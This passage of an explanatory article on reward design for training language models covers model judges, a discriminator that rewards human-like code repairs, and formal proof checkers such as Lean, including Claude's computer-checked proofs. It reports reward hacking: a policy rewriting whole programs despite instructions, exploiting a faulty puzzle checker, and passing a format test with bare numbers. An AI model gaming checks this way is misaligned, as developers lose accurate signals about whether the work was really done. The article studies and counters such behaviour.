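| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, original model as judge | 39.3% | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 41.0% | 5.32 |

Training with the stronger judge gave both models their highest quality scores, and Qwen3-4B scored nearly as well with its own original version as the judge. So a judge can supply some of what the check leaves out, even when it is no stronger than the model was before training. The scores somewhat favour the judges, because GPT-5.6 Sol assigned them using the same instructions as the training judges. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, the likelihood bonus usually did better than either judge.

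### Adding human examples to a test

People's work can also reveal requirements that a test leaves out. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to repair short Python programs. With a pass/fail reward alone, the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. The new programs passed, but a programmer would have to reread all the code to see what had changed.

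The researchers then trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human repairs from the policy's. The reward was the test result multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the repair. A small repair that passes and looks 70% likely to be human gets a reward of 0.7, a complete rewrite that passes might get 0.1, and a human-looking repair that fails gets 0. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the test alone, and the edits were close in size to human ones. With the discriminator alone, the model learned to imitate the look of a good repair by making small edits, but its accuracy didn't improve.

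The method also gave some protection against a bad test. A policy trained only on a deliberately faulty checker for number puzzles learned to exploit the fault. With the discriminator, the share of puzzles it truly solved rose from 20% to 60%. The discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest answers, so when a trick becomes common, it learns to treat the trick as a sign that a model wrote the answer. However, the reward also penalises good solutions that people wouldn't have written, and the method needs thousands of human examples.

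### Proofs that a computer can check

Proof-checking software such as Lean gives the pass/fail signal least prone to false passes. Someone writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and the software checks whether each step follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms, so confident wording doesn't affect the result.

In 2026, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic. It worked largely on its own for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard confirmed that the proof assumes only the axioms of mathematics. In November, Anthropic reported that its newest model had formalised the theorem in 30 hours.

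People can trust this result without reading all 13 million lines. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A mathematician can compare that sentence with its Lean version in a few minutes, and the software checks the proof.

As a training reward, a proof checker would give almost no false passes as long as the developer chooses the statement to be proved in advance. If the policy also writes the statement, it can get the reward by proving something easier. The checker would also give a proof with the right idea and one missing step the same 0 as nonsense. On hard problems, every proof in a group may therefore fail, which gives the policy no training signal.

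Software is harder to describe in one sentence. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzzing tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Even a 100-byte input has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. Claude turned these tests into formal statements and proved that no input up to a set size could cause a memory error.

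OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the limit as 64 megabytes and the total length as about 180 million lines, written for the Rocq proof checker. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

These proofs rule out memory errors, a dangerous class of bugs, but a library without memory errors can still return the wrong result. The proofs also apply to the test programs built from each library, so they provide little evidence about functions those programs never call.

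### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Someone still has to judge whether the proven statement matches what the user wants. Suppose a developer proves that the sales program flags exactly the days when revenue is more than two standard deviations from the average. The shop takes £1,000 on most days and £2,000 every Saturday. Saturdays are about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so the program flags every one of them. The proof is valid, but the owner wanted the program to flag unusual days, and £2,000 is normal for a Saturday.

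A model can make this sort of mistake when it translates a claim into formal language. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a test in which a program had to formalise a deliberately wrong step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 45. The program declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study the paper cites, Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics.

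A formal description of a program can also be wrong. When researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, it essentially reproduced the appendix of the paper that introduced Etcd's underlying method. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries mostly avoid this problem because they are about the compiled code itself.

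Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing how much expertise it takes. But users report the same difficulty. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company left most of the proofs to Claude while its staff compared the English and Lean theorems side by side. Writing the definitions that everything else relied on was harder than writing the proofs. A second model can help with these comparisons, but in one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, model judges missed a quarter of the faulty statements.

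### What makes a check useful

A check is more useful when its result depends less on the policy's own beliefs, when the policy can't easily raise its score without doing the work, and when the check covers more of what the user wants. Making a check pass/fail doesn't guarantee any of these.

Checks of the same kind can differ in how independent they are of the policy. Hidden tests written by a maintainer are largely independent, but less so if the solution was in the policy's pre-training data. Tests that the policy writes for itself may reflect its misunderstandings, though FrontierCode recovers some independence by requiring them to fail on the original code. A proof checker is only as independent as the person or model that wrote the statement being proved.

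A precise test is also open to reward hacking. A program can check without error that a response contains five numbers, but a policy can pass by writing five numbers and nothing else. A model judge would be much harder to fool this way, at least until the policy learned to exploit the judge's own weaknesses.

Developers often have to give up some independence to get wider coverage, as Cognition did by having a model judge code quality. The reward then depends on how they combine the judge's score with the test results. If a failed test sets the whole reward to 0, a policy can't make up for broken code with a high score from the judge. But the rule also gives 0 to a working fix that fails a test only because it lacks the name "get_annotation", however highly the judge rates it.
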